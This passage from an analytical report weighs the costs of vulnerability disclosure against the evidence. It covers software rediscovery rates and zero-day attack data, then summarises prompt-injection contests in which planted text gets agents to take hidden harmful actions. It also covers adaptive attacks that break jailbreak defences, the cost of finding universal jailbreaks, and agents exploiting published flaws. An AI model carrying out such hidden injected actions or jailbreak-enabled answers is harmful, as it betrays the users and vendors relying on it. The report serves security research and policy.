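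The two studies' results differ a great deal even over similar periods. Within three months of the first report, the rate was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. One reason is that the flaws came from different finders. Herr and colleagues included any serious flaw that anyone reported, and they counted cases where an outsider and Google's own testing system found the same flaw. BUSBY looked for flaws that would get an attacker into a system, and may have searched in ways that public bug hunters don't. Figures from the bounty company Bugcrowd suggest that the most valuable flaws are less often found by more than one person. Its customers received duplicate reports for 16.9% of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two tiers.

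The measurements also start at different points in a flaw's life. The vendors' records start when someone reports a flaw, which may be just when a new tool or a rumour has led several people to examine the same code. Ablon and Bogart's yearly figure covers flaws of all ages, many of which had already escaped notice for years.

Part of the gap may also come from the choice of average. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a BUSBY exploit survives 6.9 years on average before outsiders disclose its flaw. Their model assumes the same risk every year, which implies that about 13% of exploits are lost to disclosure each year, more than twice the 5.76% they give for a stockpile. The two calculations use different sets of exploits. The survival estimate covers 127 with a known discovery date and a clear fate, while the stockpile figure is a median across years that varied widely and includes exploits of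 uncertain status. Even so, the often-quoted 6% looks less reliable because the same data also yield 13%.

Neither study measured how often two attackers hold the same flaw, although that rate matters most to a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. Ablon and Bogart compared one private group's flaws with publicly known ones. They point out that the overlap between two private groups could be higher, because both may use similar techniques, or lower, because a group with a few working exploits for a target has little reason to look for more.

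A rediscovery rate also differs from q, the share of would-be attackers who already know of a weakness. If a hundred attackers each have an independent 1% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of them probably will, but on average only one in a hundred will know of it. So even when a high rediscovery rate shows that a secret is unsafe, publishing it could still inform many attackers.

Ablon and Bogart's data also give some idea of what withholding an exploit achieves. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw. They finished 71% within a month, though one took 955 days. Publishing a description without code might therefore delay a similar team of specialists by about three weeks and stop a novice altogether. Ablon and Bogart also report that experienced developers can find a bug from just a hint that a particular library contains one, and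 that some researchers therefore avoid even hypothetical remarks.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

Measuring whether attacks increase after a weakness is published requires a count of attacks from before publication. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) produced such a count retrospectively, using data from 11 million computers that ran products from the antivirus company Symantec.

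They started from flaws with CVE numbers and used Symantec's public descriptions to identify malicious programs that exploited each one. From antivirus reports they obtained the digital fingerprints of the files involved. They then searched for those fingerprints in a separate history of files users had downloaded. If a malicious file had appeared on someone's computer before the flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack, even though nobody could have recognised it at the time.

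They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously known that 11 of these were exploited before disclosure. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Most reached only a few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of distinct malicious files by a factor of 183 to 85,000.

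This fits the theory that publishing a flaw draws in new attackers. A few people used each flaw selectively while it was secret, and then many people used it indiscriminately. But the largest growth factors partly reflect small starting numbers. An attack that reaches 300,000 computers has grown 100,000-fold if it started on three, but only 100-fold if it started on 3,000.

The cause of the rise is also hard to identify. Disclosure often comes with a patch, which attackers can study to work out the flaw it repairs. The original attackers may also use an exploit more freely once it is about to lose its value. Bilge and Dumitras therefore measured the combined effect of everything that accompanies disclosure, whereas a researcher usually wants to know the effect of publishing one more page of detail. The threshold for disclosure depends on how many attacks succeed, which the number of attacks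 does not show. After disclosure, antivirus programs begin to detect the exploit and some users install the patch, so attacks can multiply while a smaller share of them do harm.

Two kinds of case are missing from the data. The first is attacks that nobody ever caught, because Bilge and Dumitras worked backwards from malware that Symantec eventually identified. The count of 18 flaws is therefore a minimum, and if the attackers who stayed hidden were mostly active before disclosure, the data also exaggerate the rise in attacks after it. The second is flaws that a researcher discovers and no attacker has used, because attackers had found all 18 flaws before the public did. Attacks on a flaw of the second kind start from zero, so their increase can't be expressed as a factor.

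Bilge and Dumitras found that, in a wider set of flaws exploited by malware on users' computers, exploits for 42% appeared in the field within 30 days after disclosure. They infer that criminals watch closely for new disclosures.

### Which flaws attackers use, and how soon

Attackers appear to ignore most published flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities since 2021 to help organisations decide what to fix first. A flaw enters the catalogue if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy, such as a patch.

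A flaw's presence in the catalogue is good evidence that attackers have used it, but its absence is poor evidence that they haven't, because someone has to notice an attack, work out which flaw it used, and tell CISA. Dividing the number of entries by the number of published flaws therefore gives a minimum for the share that attackers exploit. The catalogue also doesn't record the number of victims, so a flaw used against one embassy is listed the same way as one used against thousands of companies.

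The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates, for each flaw with a CVE number, the probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes EPSS. The estimates come from a statistical model trained on earlier flaws to predict whether security companies' sensors would record an attempt. Its inputs include the software's maker, the flaw's type, age and severity ratings, and whether exploit code is publicly available. In the data that EPSS's developers have used, attackers had targeted roughly one in twenty published flaws.

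Such sensors mostly recognise attacks for which someone has written a signature, a pattern that identifies a known exploit. If attackers use a flaw in a way that no signature matches, the model treats it as unexploited and learns to give similar flaws a low score. Sensors also record attempts, whether or not they succeed. Public exploit code helps to predict attacks, but this doesn't prove that publishing code causes them. A flaw that gives complete control of a popular product attracts both researchers who write demonstrations and criminals who would have attacked it without them.

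A low share of exploited flaws makes publication less worrying on average, as Brundage and colleagues suggested. But the average includes thousands of minor bugs in obscure programs, so a serious flaw in a product with millions of users probably has a higher chance of being attacked than one in twenty.

Defenders now have less time to repair the flaws that attackers do use. *Time to exploit* is the interval between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, and the estimate for 2025 is −7 days. A negative figure means that, on average, exploitation came before the patch.

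*M-Trends 2026* (Google Cloud, 2026) concludes that exploitation now routinely begins before a patch is out. That may be true, but an average time to exploitation can't establish it. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The mean is −7 days, even though the patch came first for nine of the ten flaws. The median, or the share of flaws exploited before the patch, would be more informative. The average also leaves out every flaw that nobody exploited, so it can't show how soon attackers will exploit a typical flaw.

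Disclosure may lead more attackers to exploit a flaw that others are already exploiting. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before a patch existed. Help Net Security reports that three more exploited it after patches came out in late July. Those three may have learned of the flaw from the disclosure, but they could also have bought the exploit or copied it from an earlier attack.

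The metrics in the Google report come from targeted attacks investigated during 2025 by Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business. Organisations that call in such a firm are not a random sample, and they can only do so once someone has noticed a break-in. SecurityWeek reports that the victims detected 52% of the breaches themselves and learned of 34% from an outside party. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, compared with 11 days in 2024 and 146 in 2015. Espionage groups are harder to catch because they target routers and similar devices, which typically lack software that records suspicious activity. If investigators miss the earliest attacks on a flaw, the true time to exploit is even shorter than the estimate, and if they miss all of them, the flaw is left out of the average.

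### Embargoes when many people have the same tools

Most of these measurements predate language models that can search code for flaws. In 2026 some open-source maintainers began to doubt whether flaws found by such models still called for private reporting and an *embargo*, the period during which the people repairing a flaw keep it secret.

*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a thread on the oss-security mailing list, contains both sides of the argument. In April Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume that any flaw found with a language model's help would be easy for others to find, and to stop working on such flaws under embargo. The number of reports and the risk of early leaks were also growing. Alan Coopersmith replied in May that other maintainers under similar pressure seemed to agree, including those of the Linux kernel and three widely used programs for looking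 up internet addresses.

ROI AI, a vendor writing from its sales address, called the idea absurd. It argued that private reports let volunteers repair flaws at their own pace, while public reports put them under time pressure and help attackers. It added that one of its most effective uses of language models was collecting flaws that engineers had carelessly described in public. Attackers could do the same, which is a reason to keep details private.

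Jacob Bachmeyer answered that embargoes impose burdens that can delay the patch. An embargo may also achieve nothing if someone else runs the same tool and finds the same flaw. If that person is friendly, the project receives a duplicate report; otherwise, attacks begin while the maintainers are still keeping the flaw secret. He suggested treating duplicate reports as a sign that a flaw is already partly public, and dropping the embargo to speed up the repair.

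The disagreement is partly about how often a second person finds the same flaw before the patch is ready, and nobody in the thread gave a figure for that. ROI AI said it had sent about a dozen reports to one project and that nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that many maintainers now discard AI-generated reports without answering. Even if all twelve had been new, this would be weak evidence that rediscovery is rare. With a rediscovery rate of 22%, about the rate for Android, there would still be a 5% chance of no duplicates among twelve reports. With Chrome's rate of 10.8%, the chance would be about 25%.

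Older evidence makes Stanley's worry plausible. Herr and colleagues noted that many rediscoveries already came from people using similar or identical tools, such as programs that feed software random data until it crashes. Ablon and Bogart likewise thought that researchers who shared a technique could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Maintainers could test how much language models have changed the rate of rediscovery by comparing how often flaws found with and without them are reported more than once before being patched. This comparison would leave out flaws found by attackers, because attackers don't report them.

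But a high duplicate rate would not be enough to justify immediate publication, which also informs people who never ran the tool. Bachmeyer's point about delay is stronger, and a rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the repair time matters. Suppose an embargoed repair takes 30 days, attacks are spread evenly over time, everyone installs the patch at once, and one in five of the attackers who don't know the flaw could use it if it were published. If working in public cuts the repair to five days, publication leads to fewer attacks when at least about 4% of would-be attackers already know the flaw. If it cuts the repair only to 20 days, at least about 29% must already know. Maintainers who drop embargoes are therefore relying on faster repairs as well as frequent rediscovery. Publication is riskier if users are slow to install patches, because it then exposes them for longer.

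### Measurements that need a countable flaw

Measuring a rediscovery rate requires a way to tell whether two people have found the same flaw. This is usually possible for a browser bug because both reports lead to the same faulty code. Herr and colleagues could reject one supposed duplicate in Chrome because engineers had traced it to a different program. Prompt injection has no such test, and two hidden messages with different wording may exploit the same tendency in a model. With no change in what attackers can do, the rate could be close to 100% if the flaw is defined as the tendency, which almost everyone in the field has already rediscovered, or close to zero if it is defined as the exact wording, which hardly anyone else will ever produce.

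Measuring time to exploit and the lifespan of an exploit requires dates, which depend on versions and patches. Ablon and Bogart dated an exploit's death from the patch or public post that revealed its flaw. Even in their data, some flaws disappeared without either, because developers rewrote the code for other reasons. This may be the normal case for AI systems. A vendor can update a hosted model without giving the public a new version number, and a jailbreak may stop working, or start working again, without anyone intending it. If the vendor only mitigates the weakness and never fixes it, there is no patch date to measure from.

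Bilge and Dumitras's method and EPSS both rely on attacks leaving a recognisable trace, such as a file with a known fingerprint or network traffic that matches a signature. A malicious instruction in an email is ordinary text that an attacker can reword for every victim. The victim's computer may hold no record of what the model did, because the model runs on the vendor's servers. An antivirus company searching its archives for such attacks could find very few even if they were common.

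CISA's catalogue lists a vulnerability only if it has a CVE number, a remedy and evidence that someone has exploited it. EchoLeak lacked only the evidence of exploitation. Memory errors in machine-learning libraries can also qualify in principle. Evasion of classifiers in general cannot, however often attackers use it, because it has no vendor, version or patch. Investigations of break-ins are less restricted, because an investigator can work back from stolen data to the cause without a CVE number or a patch date. But the victim has to notice the theft, and someone has to have recorded what the model read.

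## Laboratory attacks and red-teaming contests

Researchers who can't find records of real attacks can attack a system themselves and count how often they succeed. This is called *red-teaming*, and it usually produces an attack success rate. The researchers make four choices, each of which can multiply that rate or cut it to almost zero. They choose a target, which may be a model alone, a model with an added defence, or a complete product. They decide how much access the attacker has, from the model's internal parameters down to a box for typing messages. They also set the number of attempts allowed and define what counts as success.

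### What counts as success

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models worked as *agents*, meaning they could take actions such as running commands or clicking through a website. In each scenario, players could plant text in something the model would read, such as an email, and had to get the model to take a particular harmful action. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model's final reply also gave the user no sign of what had happened.

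By these rules, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. But players asked for a formal verdict on only a quarter of their attempts, after seeing how the model had responded. Of those, 12.8% succeeded. The rate for a single model varies even more with the definition, as the table shows for the least and most resistant models.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that met all the rules for success | 8.5% | 0.5% |
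| Attempts in which the model took the harmful action, hidden or not | about 16% | 1–3% |
| Scenarios, out of 37, in which at least one attempt succeeded | 100% | 35% |
| Attacks that had worked on some model and also worked on this one | 45% | 2.5% |

Someone advertising Opus 4.5 could truthfully quote the 0.5% figure for a single attack attempt, while someone warning against it could quote the 35% figure for the combined efforts of more than a hundred people. A disclosure decision requires a figure between these, the share of individual attackers who would eventually succeed.

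The type of agent attacked mattered less in this contest. Players succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that used tools such as email, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer screen, and 2.5% on programming agents.

The attacker's route to the model made a larger difference in an earlier Gray Swan contest, held in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models for $171,800 in prizes. The success rate was 5.7% when players typed to the model directly and 27.1% when they planted text in material it would read. The paper gives an overall average of 12.7%, although about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. The figures probably differ because the paper divides successes by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts.

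### Repeated attempts

If an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, by the formula given earlier.

That is only true if nobody stops the attacker. Suppose the vendor notices 10% of failed attempts and closes the account at once. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 17%. With ten accounts, it rises to about 84%, so closing accounts works only if new ones are hard to get. The attempts also have to be worth the money. If each costs $1 in fees and labour, a success costs $50 on average, which is worthwhile if it brings in $1,000 but not if it brings in $20.

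The contest results suggest that attempts are far from independent. Players made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5. If each had had the same 0.5% chance of success, and players had spread them evenly over the 37 scenarios, at least one attempt would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. Players succeeded in only 13. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on the same model again. Success therefore depended much more on having a good attack for the scenario than on luck. Some attackers might fail a hundred times in a row, while others with the right text succeed almost immediately.

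Working attacks can be reused, which makes it more important to know who has them. The organisers of the earlier contest collected attacks that had worked for players and tried them on 19 models. With one query per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten queries most models did so in nearly all of them. Two of the models had not been in the contest, so someone who obtained the collection could attack models that nobody had yet studied in this way, without discovering any new attacks.

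A few people can also supply attacks for many others. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked on several models and scenarios with small changes, and four players contributed all the attacks in four of these families. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models in the contest 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen, which anyone can download, worked on Opus. Publishing an attack on the most resistant product may therefore expose users of many other products. Gray Swan gave the attacks on each company's models to that company, and published 95 that worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. This protected the closed models, but users of Qwen depend on whoever runs their copy to add a defence.

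The contests mainly address two of the five questions about an attacker, skill and the number of attempts. The organisers settled the other three in advance. In the later contest, they gave players a place to plant their text, showed them the agent's conversation so far and told them exactly which action to aim for. Prizes replaced whatever a real attacker would want. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

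### What access to a model is worth

Gmail scans attachments for malware. To save time, it uses a small neural network, Magika, to help identify each file's type and send it to the right specialised scanner. If Magika misjudges the type, the wrong scanner examines the file and may miss the malware. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an attacker could cause such mistakes by changing a few bytes of a file. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind, but they didn't need inside knowledge of the model because Google had already published Magika and Gmail used an identical copy.

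With this full access, they made Magika misjudge nearly all of 1,130 test files by changing ten bytes in each. They then tested seven common file types with the added requirement that the files still work, and changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases.

They then tested attacks by someone who knows Magika's design but not the exact model in use. They prepared ten-byte changes on one copy and tried them on a separately trained copy, and the success rate fell to 35%. When they trained several copies and looked for changes that fooled them all, the rate rose nearly to that of an attacker with full access. Keeping the model secret therefore hindered attackers with little computing power much more than those with enough to train several copies.

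Google eventually deployed a defence that scrambles the model's input with a secret key. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models and could change 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who sends many queries to the defended system itself, or who has full access to it, can do better.

These rates measure success against Magika alone. To test the complete system, the researchers sent one malicious PDF from one Gmail account to another, and Gmail delivered it. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs already missed, and the changes needed for the attack could prevent some victims' computers from opening it. The test showed that the whole attack was possible, but a success rate can't be estimated from one file.

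The number of bytes changed is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Criminals have no reason to keep it small, just as they have no reason to stay within the limit ε in the usual declared threat model for evasion. Nasr and colleagues point out that malware is still malware after someone changes a thousand bytes. They use the measure because it lets them compare defences, and because a model that fails after a tiny change is clearly fragile.

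The test provides good evidence on access and some on the computing power an attacker needs. It assumes that the attacker knows of the weakness and has the skill to use it. The second assumption is demanding because, as the researchers observe, people who can write effective malware often lack the expertise to fool a neural network. They would have to learn it or find a partner. The test also doesn't show whether they would make that effort, and few real attackers are known to have used such methods.

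### Attackers who adapt to a defence

Developers have often tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, which shows only how well the defences stop attackers who reuse those methods. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. Some of the attacks came from automated searches, and others from more than 500 people in an online contest. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter that looks for malicious text, did better than three similar filters, but attackers still got past it 71% of the time.

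The retest of one defence, MELON, suggests how much knowing the details of a defence helps an attacker. MELON compares the model's behaviour in two runs, and relies on the attacker not knowing what happens in the second. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it full details of the defence. Secrecy therefore gave limited protection against this search. An attacker without a powerful search program might have depended more on the details.

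These percentages come from long searches, so they don't measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds. One well-known automated method makes 256,000 queries, in 500 rounds of 512, to produce one short attack. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, explaining that they want to know whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. When they tested filters, they also gave the automated attacker each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a vendor would have good reason to hide. They therefore give the attacker knowledge, access and attempts, and supply much of the skill themselves.

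The assumptions are reasonable for judging a claim that a defence is secure, since that claim should hold against the strongest attacker. They are less suitable for estimating m, the share of attackers that a mitigation stops. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attackers who copy known attacks but 5% of those who adapt. It stops about 80% of all attackers if four in five copy, but about 24% if four in five adapt. In the worked illustration above, publishing the well-known weakness reduced attacks if a mitigation stopped at least 32% of attackers, so this filter would justify publication in the first case but not in the second. Neither the original tests nor the retests show how many attackers adapt. Nasr and colleagues think filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

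People also did better than the automated search. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contest players collectively succeeded in all of them. But a case counted if any one of the hundreds of players succeeded, so the result doesn't show what a typical player could do.

### Hours and dollars

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how long its experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The experts needed ten minutes to make the first model answer forbidden questions about biological weapons and similar misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. The resulting jailbreaks worked about equally well. The institute had by then found a universal jailbreak for every system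 it had tested, so recording only whether each safeguard failed would not have shown this difference.

The cost of an attack can be estimated from the hours it takes. If an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, the first jailbreak cost about $17 and the second more than $700. A longer attack also gives the vendor more time to notice it and a casual attacker more reason to give up. A well-funded group could still easily pay for seven hours of expert work.

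Some of the forty-fold difference reflects what other people had already published rather than better safeguards. The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, whereas for the second model the experts had to develop a new jailbreak. Most of the seven hours also went into discovery, which only the first attacker has to do. If the institute had published the finished jailbreak, other people might have needed only minutes to use it, until the vendor blocked it. The hours that experts spend on a jailbreak therefore roughly indicate how much work its publication would save an attacker, just as the median of 22 days that BUSBY's developers spent on each exploit does for software.

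The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, but the comparison includes no novices. The time its experts needed also varied with the vendor and the type of request. Jailbreaks for biological misuse were often much harder to find than others, and the experts quickly jailbroke models that anyone could download. The institute's measurements cover systems released up to October 2025.

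FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has expressed the effort of jailbreaking newer models in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations of these components, and 500 assembled by experts, on each of four models. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The table shows how many combinations were universal. The lower limit on cost for the last two models comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

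| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by experts | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,000 |

Combinations chosen with expert guidance were about 12 times as likely to work on Grok as those chosen at random, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. This is direct evidence that skill matters, though random choice is a poor stand-in for a novice. A novice might choose more sensibly than chance, or might copy a popular jailbreak that the vendor had already blocked. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit.

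The results for Fable 5 and Sol are less reassuring than they look. Even if 0.3% of the random combinations worked, a thousand tries would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. More importantly, Timm and colleagues left attacks that change in response to the model's answers for later versions of the test. Many of the 12 defences that Nasr and Carlini's team broke with such attacks had done well against fixed ones. Fable 5 and Sol might hold up better, but this test can't show that. FAR.AI itself presents the test as a minimum standard that doesn't guarantee security.

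Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker refused by one model could look for another that will help. Spending $14,000 on Fable 5 would make sense only if that model could do something that Grok, at $58, could not. This applies to jailbreaks because the attacker chooses the model. With prompt injection, the victim has already chosen it, so a company benefits more from picking a more resistant assistant.

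Both sets of measurements provide some evidence about the skill and cost that attempts involve, assuming that the attacker has heard of jailbreaks, can keep using an account, and wants what the model would provide. The AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

### Why testers are not a sample of attackers

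Contest players have several advantages over real attackers. The organisers choose a target for them, show them how the model responds, and don't close their accounts after a failure. Players in Gray Swan's later contest made an average of about 585 attempts each, and a vendor might well notice an ordinary customer doing the same. A real attacker who wants to use prompt injection may first have to find out which assistant the victim uses, what it can do, and how to get it to read the attacker's text.

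Other differences could make real attackers more successful. Prizes averaged less than $5 per successful attack in that contest and less than $3 in the earlier one. Many players probably also competed for fun or reputation, but a criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars can justify much more work on a single attack. The earlier contest also rewarded speed and the number of successes, but a thief may need only one attack that works reliably. Contest results therefore don't set a firm upper or lower limit on what real attackers can do.

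Paid experts are even less typical of attackers. The AI Security Institute chose its testers for their ability, and companies cooperate with it to find and fix weaknesses. Seven hours of their time may be a reasonable estimate for a capable professional, but we can infer little from it about the less skilled attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who could use a published jailbreak but not invent one.

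Collecting more attempts from the same kinds of people wouldn't solve this. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate of attacks on agents with tools. This narrow interval allows only for chance variation among attempts, not for differences between players and criminals. It is probably too narrow even for the players, because a few skilled people contributed a disproportionate share of the successes and often reused the same ideas. A different group of 464 people might have produced a rate well outside it.

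Rankings of models are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Most models in the later contest faced between 130 and 160 players who didn't know which model they were attacking, and the rankings stayed largely the same as attempts accumulated. A model that resists these players much better than its competitors will probably resist many other attackers better too, though it's harder to say by how much.

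The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from an AI developer that takes part in Gray Swan's tests, lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026. It also describes a new three-week contest against agents as companies deploy them. This makes the targets more realistic, but the attackers are still volunteers who know they are allowed to attack. Differences between rounds are hard to interpret if the models, scenarios and players all change at once. Neither of the 2025 contests gave some players more information than others, so their results can't show how much a published description would have helped.

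## Experiments on how much a disclosure helps an attacker

The most direct way to measure how much a published description helps attackers is to give it to some, withhold it from others, and compare the results. Researchers have done this several times, though with AI agents as the attackers and mostly with ordinary software as the target. Agents suit this comparison because the same agent can attempt to exploit a flaw with and without the description, remembering nothing between attempts, whereas a person would remember what they had read.

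### The same agent with and without a description

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 flaws in websites, Python packages and similar software. "One-day" flaws are public, but some users have not patched them yet. Given the public description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13 (87%) in at least one of five attempts and succeeded in 40% of all attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one (7%).

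The test covered only fifteen flaws, so neither success rate is precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% with the descriptions and from almost zero to 32% without them. Because these ranges don't overlap, the descriptions very probably helped. Fang and colleagues left out flaws they couldn't reproduce, in some cases because the description was too vague, so the remaining descriptions were probably more useful than average. The agent could also search the web, where a description may have led it to further details.

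The descriptions seem to have helped the agent exploit flaws as well as find them. Without them, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases but could exploit only one. A description can therefore supply some of the skill an attacker lacks, as well as the knowledge. That help wasn't enough for the nine other models in the test, which exploited nothing even with the descriptions.

Later benchmarks repeated the comparison. *CVE-Bench* (2025) covers web applications, and *CyberGym* (2025) covers 1,507 memory errors in widely used programs. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing weaknesses in AI systems, with 72 flaws in 12 open-source projects for building or running AI agents.

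| Target | Attacking model | Success without description | Success with description | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 flaws in open-source software | GPT-4 | 7% | 87% | Exploiting the flaw in at least one of five attempts |
| Web applications | GPT-4o | up to 13% | up to 25% | Any of eight kinds of attack, through any flaw |
| 1,507 memory errors | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% | An input that triggers the flaw |
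| 72 flaws in AI-agent software | GPT-5.1-Codex | 59% | 88% | An attack that a separate program confirmed |

The benefit of a description ranges from 6 to 80 percentage points, partly because the experiments counted different things as success. In *CVE-Bench*, an agent could succeed through a flaw other than the one described, and one of the three agents did better without the descriptions because it found easier flaws. Even with a description of a flaw in a payroll program, that agent broke in through a simpler one in the login form. An attacker who just wants to get in may gain little from a report on a difficult flaw if the product also has easy ones.

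In *CyberGym*, the descriptions had a median length of 24 words, and the agent had to build an input that made a large program crash. Of the 142 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, the agent triggered 5 without the description and 8 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Liang and colleagues' results need more care because many of the 72 flaws they tested are ordinary bugs in the software around a model. In only 13 does the attack arrive through something the agent reads, such as a retrieved document. For those 13, the description raised the success rate from 59% to 72%, a difference of fewer than two flaws. The attacking system could also read the target's source code, which an outsider attacking Claude or Copilot can't do. The description included the vulnerable operation and the attack's goal, which is more than some public notices contain.

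Agents succeeded without a description much more often in this test than in Fang and colleagues' test two years earlier, but the targets were too different for the comparison to measure progress. If agents are getting better at finding flaws unaided, withholding a description will protect users less than it used to.

### From an advisory to a working exploit

Other researchers gave every attacker the public information and measured how often it was enough to produce an exploit. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system of cooperating agents, and its results on 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025. It produced working exploits for 428 of them (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. In earlier tests, a success took about 18 minutes. For comparison, the researchers cite a project in which 43 people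 spent 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws, or almost ten hours per flaw.

CVE-GENIE could read patches as well as advisories, and some advisories already contained a proof of concept. In those cases, part of its work was getting someone else's attack to run. But many of its failures came before it could attempt an attack. In a trial on 60 flaws, it installed the vulnerable software for only 32 and exploited 16 of those. A real attacker whose target is already running the software might not need to install it.

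In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models six levels of detail about 68 flaws, from a bare description to full advisories and related code. The quality of the exploits improved substantially when the models also received structured data from the US National Vulnerability Database, but further detail added little. The study doesn't establish whether withholding the later parts of an advisory would hinder attackers, because nobody ran the exploits. Another model scored them out of 26, with points for documentation and for avoiding damage, so the score could level off while the share of working exploits kept rising.

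*CyberGym* did run its agents' attacks. Agents succeeded much more often when they received a record of where the program had crashed as well as the description, and more often still when they also received the patch. Attackers can usually read the patch for open-source software, no matter what the advisory leaves out.

An attacker who has a proof of concept may still have to do most of the work of building an exploit. Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, gave agents an input that triggered a flaw and asked them to turn it into a working exploit. Of 898 flaws in the Linux kernel, Google's JavaScript engine and other programs, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%), mostly with the models' safeguards switched off. Software researchers who publish a proof of concept but not the exploit are therefore withholding something that even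 strong agents usually failed to build. With prompt injection, there may be much less left for the attacker to do. Someone who has the exact text that made an assistant send files to a researcher's account may only have to substitute their own account.

For attacks on models themselves, the closest evidence concerns jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used agents to turn 30 published attacks into working programs, which took 28 minutes on average. The programs' success rates were close to those in the original papers. For five attacks, the researchers also compared versions built from the paper alone, which had an average success rate of 66.5%, with versions built from the paper and the original code, which averaged 86.3%. The code added only about 5 percentage points for the simplest attacks, but almost 49 for the most complicated one. The average may exaggerate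 the benefit of code, because the researchers chose some of the five attacks for having improved most on the original results. Even so, leaving out the code seems to give little protection when a paper fully explains a simple attack.

### How AI tools change what attackers can do

Between February and April 2025, the security company Forescout tested about 50 AI models on four tasks. Two were to find a flaw in a short piece of code, and two were to build an exploit for a small vulnerable program. About a year later, in 2026, it gave the same tasks to eight newer models. All eight found both flaws, but they did less well at building exploits.

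| Task | Models that failed in 2025 | Models that failed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier exploit | 66% | 4 of 8 |
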